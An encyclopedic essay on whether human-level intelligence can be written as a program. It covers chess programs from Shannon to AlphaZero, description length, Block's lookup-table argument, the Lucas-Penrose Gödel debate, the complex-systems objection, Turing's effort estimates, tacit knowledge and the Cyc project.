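# Can human-level intelligence be specified as a program?

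## What it would mean to specify intelligence as a program

A program is a finite text of instructions that a computer can carry out without further guidance. Specifying human-level intelligence as a program would mean writing such a text for a machine that performs about as well as people across the range of intellectual tasks, from translation and planning to conversation and scientific research. Since the 1950s, researchers have disagreed about whether anyone can write that text, how long it would have to be, and whether the lack of it is what holds machine intelligence back. They have disagreed partly because they have had different texts in mind.

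In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They wrote that the computers of the day might well be too small and slow to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but that the larger obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

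"Described" is ambiguous here. It can refer to at least four tasks, and each of them turns up somewhere in the proposal:

- Giving a test of success, precise enough that a machine can check a proposed answer. The proposers called a problem "well-defined" when such a test exists.
- Writing out the target behaviour, that is, what the finished system should do in each situation. Rochester, who worked at IBM, regarded this as the ordinary way to program: the programmer supplies rules for every contingency, and the machine follows them slavishly.
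- Writing a learning procedure, a program that turns data or experience into a system with some behaviour. Minsky proposed a machine that its makers would train by trial and error, given only a criterion of success or failure. The behaviour itself appears nowhere in the text.
- Writing a search that runs through all possible answers, moves or programs and applies the test to each. The proposers brought this up in order to set it aside as inefficient.

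A text for any of these four tasks is a specification if it determines, without further judgement, what counts as the desired result. Having a specification for one task does not mean having one for the others.

### Chess as a worked example

Chess is a convenient case because its rules define exactly which moves are legal and what counts as winning. Shannon chose it partly for that reason in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), where he considered some version of all four tasks.

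It is easier to specify a test for success than a program that passes it. The rules of chess fill a few pages, and a short program can apply them to any finished game to determine who won. But following the rules is not enough to play well. Shannon played a few games against a strategy that picked legal moves at random, and generally checkmated it in four or five moves.

To write out the target behaviour in full for chess, one could compile what Shannon called a "dictionary", which gives the correct move for every possible position, so that the machine only has to look its moves up. He put the number of positions at roughly 10^43 and dismissed the design as unfeasible. Chess enthusiasts have since built such tables for positions with few pieces left, working backwards from checkmate. Lichess' *Op1*, a 2026 announcement from the free chess site, describes one that covers about 5 × 10^14 eight-piece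 positions, only 1.3 percent of the total. The table takes up 63 tebibytes, or a little over one bit per position. At the same density, a table for Shannon's 10^43 positions would be about 2 × 10^28 times as large.

People who write out behaviour by hand therefore write rules, which cover many positions at once. The rules can be complete for a small enough part of the game. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo built a device that played king and rook against a lone king and always forced mate. Shannon proposed a scoring formula for the whole game. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with half a point subtracted for each weak pawn and a tenth of a point added for each available move. The computer looks a few moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will reply as well as possible, and heads for the best score it can force. Shannon knew that this left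 out a lot. A master recognises hundreds or thousands of standard situations, and a human pupil can learn the principle of one from an example or two, but a computer needs the principle spelled out with every special case. Programmers wrote many of these principles into their programs over the following decades, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, whose designers worked in this tradition, beat the world champion. Writing out behaviour by hand therefore succeeded in chess. Alan Turing had already estimated in 1950 how much labour it would take for intelligence as a whole.

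Shannon also considered a program that would adjust its own scoring formula according to the results of its games, but the methods he could think of did not seem practical. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, made a much more ambitious version of the idea work. Their program, AlphaZero, starts with the rules of chess and a neural network, a large adjustable formula whose numbers (its weights) begin at random values. For any position the network outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the final result. AlphaZero plays against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible continuations. When a game ends, the rules give the result, and the training program adjusts the weights so as to reduce this quantity:

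l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win) and v is the result the network predicted, so the first term shrinks as the predictions improve. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities p approach π, the probabilities from the search. The last term penalizes large weights θ, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity a learning procedure is designed to improve is called its objective. This objective doesn't refer to queens, weak pawns or the safety of the king.

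After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading hand-built chess program. That training took about 20 million games of self-play, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). The fully trained system won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Silver and colleagues used the same procedure for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but they trained a separate network for each game. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The learning procedure is general, but each model it produces is a set of weights that plays one game.

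That leaves exhaustive search. In any position, the program considers every legal move, then every reply, and so on until each line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards to find the move that guarantees the best result. This program is short and complete, but it would take far too long to ever run to the end. Shannon estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives (10^3)^40, or 10^120, possible games. He wrote that a machine examining one game every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The arithmetic actually gives about 10^106 years.

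The same trick works for problems other than chess. McCarthy's 1956 paper *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* showed that one machine can solve every solvable problem for which a mechanical test exists. The machine tries candidate answers in order and divides its time among the tests, so that a test which never finishes cannot hold up the rest. It eventually finds an answer if one exists, and otherwise runs for ever. McCarthy compared the procedure to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays. He traced its inefficiency to the lack of any notion of partial success, which means the search gets no indication that it is close to an answer. For chess, Shannon's scoring formula and AlphaZero's predicted result both provide an imperfect indication. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, extends the idea of searching through all programs to intelligent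 behaviour in general.

### Description length

Description length makes precise the contrast between a huge table and a short program that could generate it. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. The choice of programming language matters little for long objects, because a program written in one language can run in another with the addition of a translator, whose length is the same for every program.

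The physicist Giorgio Parisi, in *Complexity and intelligence*, gives an example which, with two slips in the printed version corrected, reads:

```
A = 2**31 - 1
B = 7**5
I = 1
for K = 1 to A-1
    I = mod(I*B, A)
    write I
endfor
```

Suppose a program multiplies a number by 16,807, keeps the remainder after division by 2,147,483,647, writes it down and repeats. It produces about two billion numbers with no obvious pattern, which fill some 8 gigabytes. The program takes up less than a hundred bytes, so the description length of those gigabytes is tiny. Such cases are exceptions because there are far fewer short programs than long strings of digits, so most long strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

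The perfect chess dictionary has 10^43 entries, but its description length is at most a few pages of code. The exhaustive search would print the whole dictionary if it were changed to start from every position in turn and output the best move, taking the first on the list when several are equally good. Shannon also allowed for a dictionary that a chess master fills in by judgement. It would have just as many entries, but nobody knows a short program that prints it, because the entries depend on one person's habits and blind spots. The size of a behaviour when written out is therefore a poor guide to the length of the program needed to produce it.

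### Length, finding and running

"Nobody can write the program" may mean that the program would be too long to write down, that nobody has found it, or that no computer could finish running it. These are separate problems, so a program short enough to write down could still be very hard to find or impossible to finish running.

| What someone writes | Length of the text | Work of finding it | Work of running it |
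|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a won game | A few pages | None beyond knowing the rules | Negligible |
| Table of perfect moves | About 10^43 entries | A complete analysis of the game | One look-up per move |
| AlphaZero's learning procedure | Rules, network layout, search and objective, with no chess strategy | Decades of research on search and neural networks | Hours of training on some 5,000 specialised chips, then a search at each move |
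| Exhaustive search | A few pages | A paragraph of Shannon's paper | About 10^106 years for the first move |

Occasionally all three requirements are low. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon gives the whole theory of the game in a few lines. A player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under the other, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win. Exhaustive search would give the same answers but take far more computation. Shannon doubted that chess has any such formula, because its rules are arbitrary and complicated.

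No program can compute the description length of an arbitrary object. Parisi argues by contradiction. Suppose a program could list all the shortest programs in order of length. Then one could describe an object as "the output of the first program of length K on the list". Apart from the listing program, which has a fixed size, that description needs only enough bits to write down K, about 30 when K is a billion. But the object, by assumption, has no description shorter than K bits. The result rules out a general method that always finds the shortest program, but people can still find programs that are short enough to be useful, and they regularly do.

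Running time varies just as widely among short programs. Parisi's number generator finishes quickly, but exhaustive chess search, also a short program, does not. The computer scientist Charles Bennett called this third quantity logical depth, which is roughly the computing time that an object's shortest program needs to produce it.

Learning makes the work of finding a program somewhat harder to separate from the work of running it. AlphaZero's training both ran the learning procedure and found the learned model. If the learning procedure counts as the program, it was easy to write but took a lot of computation to run; if the learned model does, it took enormous work to find. The Dartmouth proposal attributed most of the difficulty to finding the program. Rochester, one of the proposers, thought that work on machine originality would probably succeed eventually, but he would not guess how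 many years or generations it might take.

### Matching people and copying them

Rochester saw two reasonable ways to give a machine originality. One was to learn how the brain produces it and copy that process. The other was to write a program that solves some class of problems requiring originality. The two aims set different standards. Human-level intelligence means performance comparable to people's, whatever happens inside the machine. A human-like system has to reproduce what people do, including their mistakes, and on stricter readings has to use similar internal steps.

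Early work on computer chess separated playing well from thinking like a person. Shannon advised against designing the machine "in our own image". He thought computers should calculate more than people do because they are fast and accurate but poor at recognition. He reports an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a master, thinking aloud, considered 44 positions before choosing a move. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat examined 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined 80,000 a second, which Silver and colleagues call "arguably" more human-like, though that is still about 1,800 times the master's total each second.

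Most founders of the field were concerned with performance. A mailing list that the organisers drew up after the Dartmouth summer gives the aim as making a machine behave in ways that would be "called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* sets this beside Minsky's similar formula, about things that "would require intelligence if done by men". McCarthy was more explicit in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, where he wrote that researchers are free to use methods that nobody has observed in people or that involve far more computing than people can do.

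The difficulty of the task depends on whether the program must match human performance or reproduce human behaviour. Many different programs could play chess at master level, and a designer needs only one of them. Very few programs would choose the same move as a particular master in every position, including the master's blunders. Even if nobody can feasibly reconstruct human behaviour from records of it, human-level performance may still be achievable in another way. A machine that outplays every grandmaster is also weak evidence that anyone understands how grandmasters think.

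The distinction is less clear outside games. Shannon's list of future applications included translating between languages and orchestrating a melody, and he observed that solutions to such problems vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. McCarthy conceded that a worthwhile problem may not be well-defined if some answers are more satisfactory than others and there is no way to tell whether a given answer could be improved. A person usually judges the quality of a translation or a melody, so a machine must capture much of human taste to do well, even if it copies nothing else about people. Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation, requires the machine to copy more than taste, because it can lose by being too quick at arithmetic.

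## Whether such a program exists in principle

The imitation game also provides the simplest argument that a program for human-level conversation exists. "Exists" is meant in the mathematical sense that some finite text would be such a program, whether or not anybody ever writes it. A dictionary listing a perfect move for every chess position exists in this sense, although no computer could store it.

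### A table of sensible replies

The philosopher Ned Block set out the argument in detail. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that talks to a judge by teletype for an hour and looks up everything it types. The argument that such a machine is possible has three premises:

1. A keyboard has a limited number of characters, and people can type only so many of them in an hour. The number of possible hour-long conversations is therefore finite.
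2. At each point in a conversation there is at least one sensible thing to type next. (If the judge asks for nonsense, nonsense is sensible.)
3. Anyone who has a reply for each of finitely many situations can list the replies in a table, and a program can look up entries in a table.

It follows that some program replies sensibly for an hour, whatever the judge types.

The table would be enormous. A typist making five keystrokes a second makes 18,000 in an hour, so a keyboard with 100 characters allows about 100^18,000, or 10^36,000, different texts, nearly all of them gibberish. Block got a tighter figure from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of these make sense and that 100 of them fit in an hour, which gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations.

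Block also described a version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point in the conversation, so the number of replies depends only on the judge's possible remarks. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, the table needs about (10^15)^50, or 10^750, replies. For a single remark by the judge it needs 10^15 replies, which a large data centre could hold, since at 100 bytes each they would take up 100 petabytes. But for two remarks it needs 10^30 replies, and for four it needs 10^60, roughly ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth.

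Block replied to this objection that the machine only had to be logically possible, not feasible. He wanted to show that behaviour alone does not make something intelligent. His machine converses perfectly, but he wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the people who filled in the table did all the thinking. The article *Behaviorism and psychologism* instead attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. Neither view affects whether the program exists. If human-level intelligence means performance, the table has it in conversation, whether or not anything in the machine thinks.

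None of the three premises concerns how people come up with their replies, so the argument would hold even if human thought depended on an immaterial soul. For the same reason, it doesn't help a programmer write the program. Block imagined "a very large and clever team" filling in the table by imagination and judgement, but that team would already need the ability the program is supposed to supply. Exhaustive search could in principle generate the chess dictionary because the rules determine who has won, but nobody has comparable rules for which replies are sensible. The table puts only an upper limit on the description length of human conversation, and a far shorter program might produce the same replies.

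The argument extends beyond typed conversation. Block pointed out that an intelligent being could have eyes like film cameras, which pass on a series of pictures in black and white dots. Only finitely many such series fit into a given time, so a table could in principle control a robot. The time limit is harder to remove, though Block noted that people have one too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. He conceded that if one ignores death, boredom and the limits of memory, people may have an unlimited capacity to converse, while his machine would still run out of entries.

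Someone who thinks the human mind is not a program can still accept the result for bounded conversations. In *Non-computability of human intelligence*, Savelyev (2018) grants that for any given judge, game and time limit, one can construct a machine that will fool the judge for that long.

### Simulating a brain

A simulation of a human body would be a much smaller program than the table. Block imagined a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in someone's body. It calculates how the particles move when light from the screen reaches the person's eyes, and from that, what the fingers type. Because the program solves the same equations over and over, a computer that can simulate an hour may be able to simulate ten years with the same hardware, whereas the table grows by a factor of 10^15 with every remark. Block thought that a simulation of the person's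 neurons, based on some adequate neurological theory "of the distant future", was more likely to be physically possible.

For this argument to work, a person's behaviour must depend only on the body's physical state and what reaches it from outside. A finite description must capture that state precisely enough. The relevant physics must also be computable, meaning a program can use the description to calculate what happens next with the precision needed.

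Chance and small measurement errors don't necessarily defeat the argument. If the physics involves chance, the program can draw random numbers and type something the person might have typed. Small errors in the starting description will make the simulation drift from the original person, but it should still behave like a person as long as the errors are no worse than the disturbances a healthy brain tolerates. A copy of a specific individual would have to meet a stricter standard.

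Whether the physics is computable is an empirical question. The logician Kurt Gödel did not believe that the mind is a machine, but he still described the brain as "to all appearances" a finite machine. Researchers often assume computability. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), for example, state at the start of *Impossibility Results in AI* that they take intelligent, goal-achieving behaviour to be computable. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects this assumption. According to Savelyev, Penrose treats the non-computability of intelligence as evidence for new physics and has worked out with Stuart Hameroff how that physics might operate in the brain. If Penrose is right, the simulation argument fails, but the table argument survives.

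### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's case begins with Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a machine can check whether any sequence of formulas is a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Every formal system has a matching machine that prints exactly its theorems, and every theorem-printing machine has a matching formal system.

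Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this result to argue that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine can prove everything in arithmetic that a human mathematician can. Its output consists of the theorems of a formal system, F.
2. By Gödel's method, one can write an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove G.
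3. If F did prove G, it could also verify that it had done so, and would therefore prove the negation of G as well. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
4. G is therefore true.
5. The mathematician can follow these steps and see that G is true, but the machine cannot prove it. The machine does not match the mathematician after all, and the same reasoning applies to any other machine.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine would have a new unprovable sentence. Lucas argued that even a machine that kept adding such sentences automatically would follow a finite rule, so the mathematician could apply Gödel's method to the machine and its rule together.

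*The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that if the argument succeeds, no machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans could be built, even in principle. But a machine whose only shortcoming was that it couldn't prove its own Gödel sentence would still perform at human level. Lucas allowed that a machine might simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour and outdo people in nearly every respect. The argument also concerns an idealised mathematician with unlimited time, since a program could store a table of all the theorems an actual person proves in a lifetime.

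Penrose defended versions of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not rely on "a knowably sound algorithm", meaning a procedure they could know to yield only truths. They might still follow a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound. *Shadows of the Mind* tries to rule this out. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) summarises the reasoning as follows. Mathematicians believe that they are really doing what they think they are doing, and not blindly following some unfathomably complex algorithm, so the procedures available to them should all be knowable. That is plausible for a proof written out line by line, but much less plausible for the mental processes by which a mathematician comes to trust a new axiom, because nobody can inspect those by introspection.

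The best-known reply concerns the move from step 3 to step 4. Step 3 shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. The mathematician can go further than the machine only by knowing that F is consistent. A consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If the mathematician's own reasoning amounts to F, the argument therefore depends on the assumption that people can know their own reasoning is consistent.

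Lucas saw the difficulty and argued that people may reasonably assert their own consistency. He regarded their contradictions as mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas people withdraw one of two contradictory statements when they notice the conflict. This shows that people try to be consistent, but not that they know they have succeeded. Lucas himself noted that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in ordinary ways of thinking, turned out to be inconsistent.

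Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how much knowledge the argument requires. Suppose we add the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to ordinary arithmetic as an extra axiom. Logicians can restate the hypothesis as the claim that no number has a certain checkable property. If the hypothesis were false, arithmetic could verify a counterexample, and the enlarged system would contradict itself. If it is true, the enlarged system contains only truths and is consistent. Knowing whether the system is consistent therefore requires knowing whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Nobody knew that in 2018. A proof made with AI settled the question in November 2026, but one can build the same example from any unsolved conjecture of this form. Someone who could judge the consistency of every formal system could settle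 all such conjectures. No machine can do that, so an argument that starts by assuming people can assumes its own conclusion.

### A machine that cannot identify its own program

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could settle, or both.

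Koellner states the proof with three sets. F contains the theorems of some formal system, K contains everything that an idealised human mind could prove, and T contains all mathematical truths. If K contains only truths and some machine matches the mind, so that F = K, then F also contains only truths. By Gödel's theorem, F omits at least one truth, φ. F also omits the negation of φ, which is false. Since F = K, the idealised mind can prove neither φ nor its negation, even though φ is true.

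Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that human reason can capture all mathematical truths, but he did not think he could prove either. He did call his disjunction a "mathematically established fact". That is also controversial, and Avron (2020) lists strong criticisms by several logicians and philosophers. Koellner proves the disjunction in a formal theory that assumes a highly idealised mind. The mathematician in this theory knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles.

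The philosopher Paul Benacerraf worked out what would follow if Lucas were a machine. Benacerraf (1967, reprinted 2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, derives a contradiction from three assumptions about some machine W:

- I can prove that W is adequate for arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything W proves is among the things I can prove.
- W can prove everything I can.

In outline, the derivation starts from the premise that I can prove only truths. My output is therefore consistent, and this short argument proves it. If I can also prove that my output includes all of W's theorems, I can prove that W is consistent. But W can prove everything I can, so W proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, W is then inconsistent, and so is my output, because it contains W's theorems.

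At least one of the assumptions must therefore be false. Lucas rejected the last and concluded that people can prove more than any machine. Benacerraf pointed out that we could equally reject one of the others. Perhaps I am a machine whose program is so complex that "I cannot ascertain what it is". Constructing a machine's Gödel sentence requires knowing its program, and observing only its output does not reveal that program.

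Later logicians confirmed that this is a coherent possibility. Within the theory that Koellner uses, William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson obtained these results:

| Claim about the idealised mind | Result |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the mind can prove | Consistent with the theory (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine does this | Consistent with the theory (Carlson) |
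| There is a particular machine of which the mind knows that it does this | Contradicts the theory (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims are easy to confuse. A mind could know that it is equivalent to some program but be unable to say which one, just as a person can know that some ticket in a raffle will win without knowing which.

The Gödel argument therefore limits what a mind can know about a program equivalent to itself. It does not rule out that such a program exists, or that someone could have it and run it. As Koellner reports, Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that if a theorem-proving computer matched mathematical intuition, people would either not know its exact specification or not know that it works correctly.

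Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, replied to Benacerraf that his argument was a method for refuting any particular version of mechanism, not a direct proof, and that it "depends on the mechanist making the first move". The method therefore can't refute a mechanist who says only that some suitable program exists, without claiming to know which one. Penrose's 1994 book contains a further argument, which supposes that one is a given machine and tries to derive a contradiction. Koellner calls the question of whether it succeeds "quite subtle", because it requires a theory of truth that covers statements about truth itself.

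### Complex systems and mathematical models

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith object on different grounds. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that allows them to operate inside a computer. The second edition (2025) keeps this core argument. Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*, 2022).

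Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, lists seven features of a "complex" system in the technical sense used here. The system's elements and their ways of interacting change over time. Different kinds of element play different roles, and several physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium, and its boundary with the environment shifts. Small differences in its starting state can grow into large ones. The system is also non-ergodic, which means that averages over its possible states do not predict the course it will take. The weather and the stock market are examples of complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mathematical models of such systems are never accurate enough for the purposes that matter. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a computer's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which reproduces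 the actual weather only in part.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a later restatement of the position, argues that computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so where people cannot construct an adequate model of a behaviour, no amount of computation will reproduce it. The objection therefore does not concern speed or hardware.

Taken literally, that conclusion conflicts with the table argument, since the table reproduces an hour of sensible conversation without containing a model of a brain. Landgrebe and Smith can more plausibly claim that nobody will ever manage to produce a program with human-level intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a 2024 reply to the book, similarly maintains that the book shows only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques, and that a perfect model of the brain may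 be unnecessary and even unhelpful.

Simon argues that a perfect model isn't needed. Meteorologists may be unable to predict exactly when and where a hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Likewise, it may be impossible to copy one person's brain accurately but possible to build a new system with human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that people cope with complex surroundings in a way that no approximate model allows. Simon replies that people don't cope all that well with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and that flawed computer models are among their best tools for coping with hurricanes. If flawed approximations are good enough for people, they could be good enough for machines. He adds that digital systems, such as a neural network during training, can themselves be complex in most or all of the seven ways.

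The AI systems of 2026 provide evidence on what people can produce. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes an article arguing that current language models already show general intelligence, because their performance goes beyond passing a Turing test and is in some ways comparable to that of human experts. Besides the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a research system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. Scott Aaronson reported in November 2026 that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

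These achievements do not all count equally against Landgrebe and Smith. Formal proof belongs to the orderly kind of domain that they contrast with complex systems, so success there does not refute their central claim. Conversation is a better test, because according to Simon their book argues that machines will not master human language. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, Landgrebe and Smith answer that language models merely compute the most likely sequence of symbols and do not know anything. This objection concerns understanding and does not identify a conversation that a person can hold and a machine cannot. As the systems perform better, the case against human-level machine intelligence has to rest more on something other than performance.

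### Existing, being produced and being proved right

Saying that intelligence "can be a program" may mean that a suitable program exists, that someone can produce it, or that someone can prove it is the right one. An argument against one of these claims doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

A program that matches human behaviour of bounded length exists as long as the possible inputs and outputs are finite. To deny that it exists, one would have to show that human performance depends on infinitely fine differences in what reaches the senses, which neither Lucas nor Landgrebe and Smith argue. It is still an open question whether a program exists that matches an idealised mind with unlimited time.

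Whether the program can be produced depends on knowledge, labour and computing time. Landgrebe and Smith's argument addresses this question, as does the Ingenia theorem, which concerns the computing time needed to learn human-like behaviour from data. Working systems are direct evidence on this question, but they cannot be direct evidence on whether a program for an idealised mind exists.

Nobody could prove that a program is the right one without an exact definition of "right". Block assumed a definition of a sensible reply for the sake of argument and called this "an enormous concession". Even with a definition, there is no general method of checking whether a program meets it. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none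 do. They conclude that such results rule out complete guarantees of security. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, such as one that plays Nim by counting binary digits. It also does not apply when conversation length and running time are both limited, because a checker could then try every possible case, although by Block's figures an hour of conversation would require about 10^750 cases.

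## Attempts to write out intelligent behaviour by hand

Even if a program for human-level conversation exists, someone has to write it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated how much work that would take. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man". That is 125 megabytes, half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 digits, but Turing thought most of this was used to retain visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking.

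Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, one programmer would need a million days, or about 2,700 years, to write a billion digits. He concluded that sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years, which works out to about 333 working days a year each, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He added that a faster method seemed desirable. The estimate covers only the time spent writing and assumes that the programmers know what to write.

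His faster method was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. Most of the 10^9 digits would then come from teaching, which he expected to take about as much work as teaching a human child. He did not expect the first child machine to succeed, so an experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. Evolution works similarly, but the experimenter can go faster by tracing a weakness to its cause and choosing a suitable change.

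Teaching by reward and punishment alone would be slow because, as Turing noted, each one gives the pupil at most one binary digit of information. A teacher who gave one every second, day and night, would take almost 32 years to convey 10^9 digits. So Turing wanted the machine to follow orders in some symbolic language as well. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to consider the experiment a success. He also expected the teacher to know little about what was happening inside the pupil.

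Over the next few decades, many researchers took the direct route anyway and tried to write out what a competent adult knows.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Turing thought nobody could write a complete set of rules for how a person should act. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. Stopping is probably safest, but it may cause a new problem later. Turing called such rules "rules of conduct" and distinguished them from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature as they apply to a human body. A person can lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour in everything they do.

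Laws of behaviour are hard to discover by observation, even when they are short. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for an untried number.

People also have difficulty discovering the rules behind their own skills. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know how to do but cannot explain, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. Polanyi worked out that for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve should be inversely proportional to the square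 of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and memorising it would not enable a beginner to ride.

Polanyi's cycling rule fits on one line, so people's inability to state a rule they follow is no evidence that the rule is long. It does make the rule hard to extract, as the builders of expert systems found in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules taken from specialists in a narrow field. MYCIN, built at Stanford, used several hundred such rules to recommend treatment for blood infections. XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each customer's computer, saved the manufacturer DEC about $40 million a year. Programmers interviewed the specialists, turned their answers into rules, ran the program on real cases and went back to ask about the mistakes. This took so long that researchers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

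The finished systems were also brittle, meaning they failed absurdly outside their narrow field. If a user reported reddish spots on a rusty car, a medical program might diagnose measles, because no doctor had thought to mention that cars don't catch it.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the labour economist David Autor based a forecast about jobs on Polanyi's observation. Programmers can automate a task by hand only if somebody can state its steps. Autor argued that this was why computers had replaced people in bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production, but largely not in professional work that calls for judgement or creativity, or in manual work such as cleaning, cooking and care. His examples of tasks that people understand only tacitly were breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph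 and developing a hypothesis. He thought the obstacles to automating such tasks were still immense.

Machines can now do at least three of the four. Phone apps identify birds, language models write persuasive paragraphs, and AI systems have gone beyond forming hypotheses to proving some, such as the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Breaking an egg in an unfamiliar kitchen is still difficult for a robot. As a forecast, then, Autor's argument failed sooner for writing and analysis than for cooking and cleaning. (A job usually combines many tasks, so machines can take over several of them without replacing the worker.)

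Polanyi's observation has held up better than the forecast. Nobody has written down the rules for a persuasive paragraph, and the systems that produce such paragraphs are models trained on examples. Autor described this workaround in 2014 but judged its results too inconsistent to rely on. He underestimated the possibility that a machine could acquire a skill nobody can explain.

### Cyc

The largest attempt to write out intelligence by hand began in 1984, when the computer scientist Doug Lenat started a project called Cyc at MCC, an American research consortium. *CYC*, the article in which Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd set out the plan, proposed to fix both brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck by giving a computer common sense. Lenat's team would write down the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked.

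Most of this knowledge does not appear in encyclopedias, because their writers assume that readers already have it. Lenat (1995) gives some examples: you have to be awake to eat; you cannot remember events that have not happened yet; and half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat planned to enter about a million such statements by hand, after which Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading and eventually by doing its own experiments.

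*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the Cyc team found statements to write. A writer would take a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and ask how a reader knows whose head is wet. The reader knows because horses have heads and barns don't. The writer then made the statement as general as possible while keeping it true in normal cases ("animals have heads"), and added that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another horse. Every statement had exceptions, so Cyc treated nearly all of them as true only by default.

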